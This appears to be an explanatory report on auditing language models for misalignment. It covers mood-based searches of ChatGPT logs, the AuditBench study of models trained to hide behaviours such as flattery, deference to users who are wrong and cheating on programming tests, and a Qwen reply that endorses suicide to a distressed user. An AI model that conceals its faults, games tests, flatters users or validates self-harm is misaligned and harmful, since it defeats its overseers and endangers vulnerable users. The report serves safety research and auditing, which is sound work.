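OpenAI also looks for failures by examining how users respond. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that could have caused the change. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec.

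A twofold increase helps in deciding which conversations to read, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. If 2 per cent of ordinary conversations contained a violation, only about 4 per cent of the selected ones would. Mood is also hard to interpret in self-harm contexts, because a user can become more distressed during a good conversation and may sound calmer after the chatbot confirms their hopelessness.

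The method groups failures into common themes, so it could miss a rare and dangerous failure among frequent minor ones. Its judges reported that GPT-5.1 was more honest and better at following instructions than GPT-5, but in tests by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies to self-harm prompts much more often than GPT-5 did. Both results could be correct, since very few ordinary conversations resemble those prompts.

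Sheahan's judges diagnose what went wrong in the text, such as misplaced confidence, but not what caused it inside the model. The best comparison so far gives only limited support to the idea that tools that read activations are better at finding that cause.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattery, encouraging emotional attachment and deferring to users who were wrong. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

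| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Varied text-completion prompts from a second model | 58.0 |
| Varied prompts for generating users' messages | 53.2 |
| Varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Some tools that read or changed activations helped with the easier models, but sparse autoencoders added little overall. Steering towards honesty made results worse because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

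Sometimes the tools produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder flagged features closely related to the hidden behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. Summaries of longer automated conversations also helped the agent identify deference to users, a behaviour close to sycophancy. It did so in 41 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 of 64 with ordinary chat alone.

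The benchmark measures whether an agent can find out what a model does, not why. The researchers also planted each behaviour through narrow training, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to find. In a separate test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents were better at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour when they had a natural language autoencoder, even without the model's training data. Black-box tools may be best for finding a failure, while internal tools may become more useful when looking for its cause.

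### An unexplained reply from Qwen

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of strange and harmful behaviour in language models, includes a good test case. The researchers, from Transluce, used automated searches to find more than 1,300 patterns in six open-weight models, and released over 175,000 transcripts. Each pattern starts from a single user message. The researchers generated many replies to similar messages to estimate how often each pattern occurs, which ranges from 1 per cent of the time to nearly 100 per cent.

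In one transcript, a user wrote about being a financial burden on their family and asked how to help the family. The user had not mentioned suicide, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B endorsed it, then offered crisis support in the same reply. The supportive part described feeling like a burden as a common symptom of depression, which contradicts the earlier advice.

Chowdhury and colleagues write that they don't yet have a good answer for why the model did this. They were searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour, so the transcript doesn't show how often people in similar situations receive such a reply. The conversation consisted of a single message, so safeguards weakening over many turns can't explain the reply.

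The table below contains analysis, not results. It shows what the remaining hypotheses predict for this reply and a test that could help distinguish them.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for the Qwen reply | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the danger | Activations show little sign of suicide risk at the end of the user's message | Apply a probe there, then state the risk openly in the message and see whether the endorsement becomes rarer |
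| It recognised the danger but did not act on it | The risk signal is already strong, but the signal for refusing is weak | Strengthen the refusal signal without changing the risk signal |
| Training rewarded agreement or task completion | The endorsement depends on the user presenting themselves as the problem to solve | Keep the facts but change the framing, then compare versions from before and after preference tuning |
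| Safety training affected only the opening | After a sympathetic opening, the model continues much like its base version | Give both versions the same opening and compare what follows |
| The model left its assistant persona | The projection on the Assistant Axis falls before the endorsement and recovers before the crisis support | Apply activation capping only to that part of the reply, with a random direction as a control |
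| The training data contained a specific fault | Related messages fail in the same way, and similar arguments appear in the data | Correct the data, retrain and measure the rate again |
| The product lacked a safeguard | The model writes the endorsement, but a suitable classifier would block it | Send the same replies through the safeguards of a deployed app |

Several of these hypotheses could be true together. A model might detect the risk, follow the user's framing because of its training, and run without a classifier that would have caught the reply. The product hypothesis could explain why the reply reached the user, but not why the model wrote it.

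The crisis support came after the endorsement, so the model may have detected the danger from the user's message, or only after its own reply had introduced the subject of suicide. Researchers could easily test this by replacing the endorsement with ordinary financial advice and letting the model continue. If it still offered crisis support, it had probably detected the danger in the user's message; if it didn't, the original support was probably a response to its own words, similar to the late harm signals that Chua and colleagues found.

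Researchers could also easily test versions of the message in which the user asks on behalf of a relative, doesn't mention the money, or asks for a list of options instead of one piece of advice. If the endorsement disappeared in only one version, the part changed in that version would be a good candidate for closer study with latent attribution or an attribution graph.

Anyone with enough computing power could run most of these tests because the model's weights are public. The main exception is the test of the training data, which needs the cooperation of Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Even a clear result would apply only to this model and this kind of message. Another model could write a very similar reply for a different reason.

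### Why developers remain stuck

**Failures are rare.** If a model gives a harmful reply to a message 1 per cent of the time, an investigator who generates 50 replies has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Collecting 35 bad replies, as in the first latent attribution study, would take about 3,500 attempts, and collecting 148 would take nearly 15,000. Testing a fix also takes many replies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 4,700 replies with the fix and another 4,700 without it.

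A large developer has the resources to do this for one known message. Finding the right message among millions of conversations is harder. The same failure might depend on something said an hour earlier, the system prompt, or a model version the company has since replaced.

Conversation logs are private. OpenAI's search for failures covers only users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models, and people discussing suicide may be especially likely to opt out. Researchers who obtain real logs also face limits on what they can share. For example, the licence for DelusionEval, a dataset from Stanford, forbids publishing excerpts in a way that makes it materially easier to identify someone. These protections are justified, but they mean a company may be the only party able to investigate a failure, and outsiders can't check its conclusion.

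**A reply can have more than one sufficient cause.** Suppose a model endorses a user's despair if it has accepted the user's premises or drifted into another persona, and in one conversation it has done both. Removing either cause alone leaves the reply unchanged, so testing one at a time would make both seem irrelevant. Testing combinations of causes quickly becomes impractical, because 100 candidate latents form 4,950 pairs, before counting larger combinations.

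**Interventions can have side effects.** Ablating the refusal direction in small models reduced refusals of people in distress, but more of the replies contained faults. Suppressing the "provocative" latent might also have side effects, since it is most active on political argument that people may have good reasons to write. To show that a change prevents harm without adding any, a developer would have to test it on disclosures, direct requests, fiction and ordinary questions about suicide prevention.

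Steering shows that the "provocative" latent can make a model validate users when it shouldn't, but not that the latent was responsible in any particular conversation. Latent attribution gives more direct evidence because it measures whether the latent was unusually active on the prompt, though its estimates are approximate. In a stronger test, the developer would return the latent to its normal level in the original conversation, generate thousands of replies, and compare the failure rate with the rate after an equally large random change. If the rate fell only when the latent was returned to normal, the latent helped make the harmful reply likely. The developer would still need to find out why training had given the latent that role.
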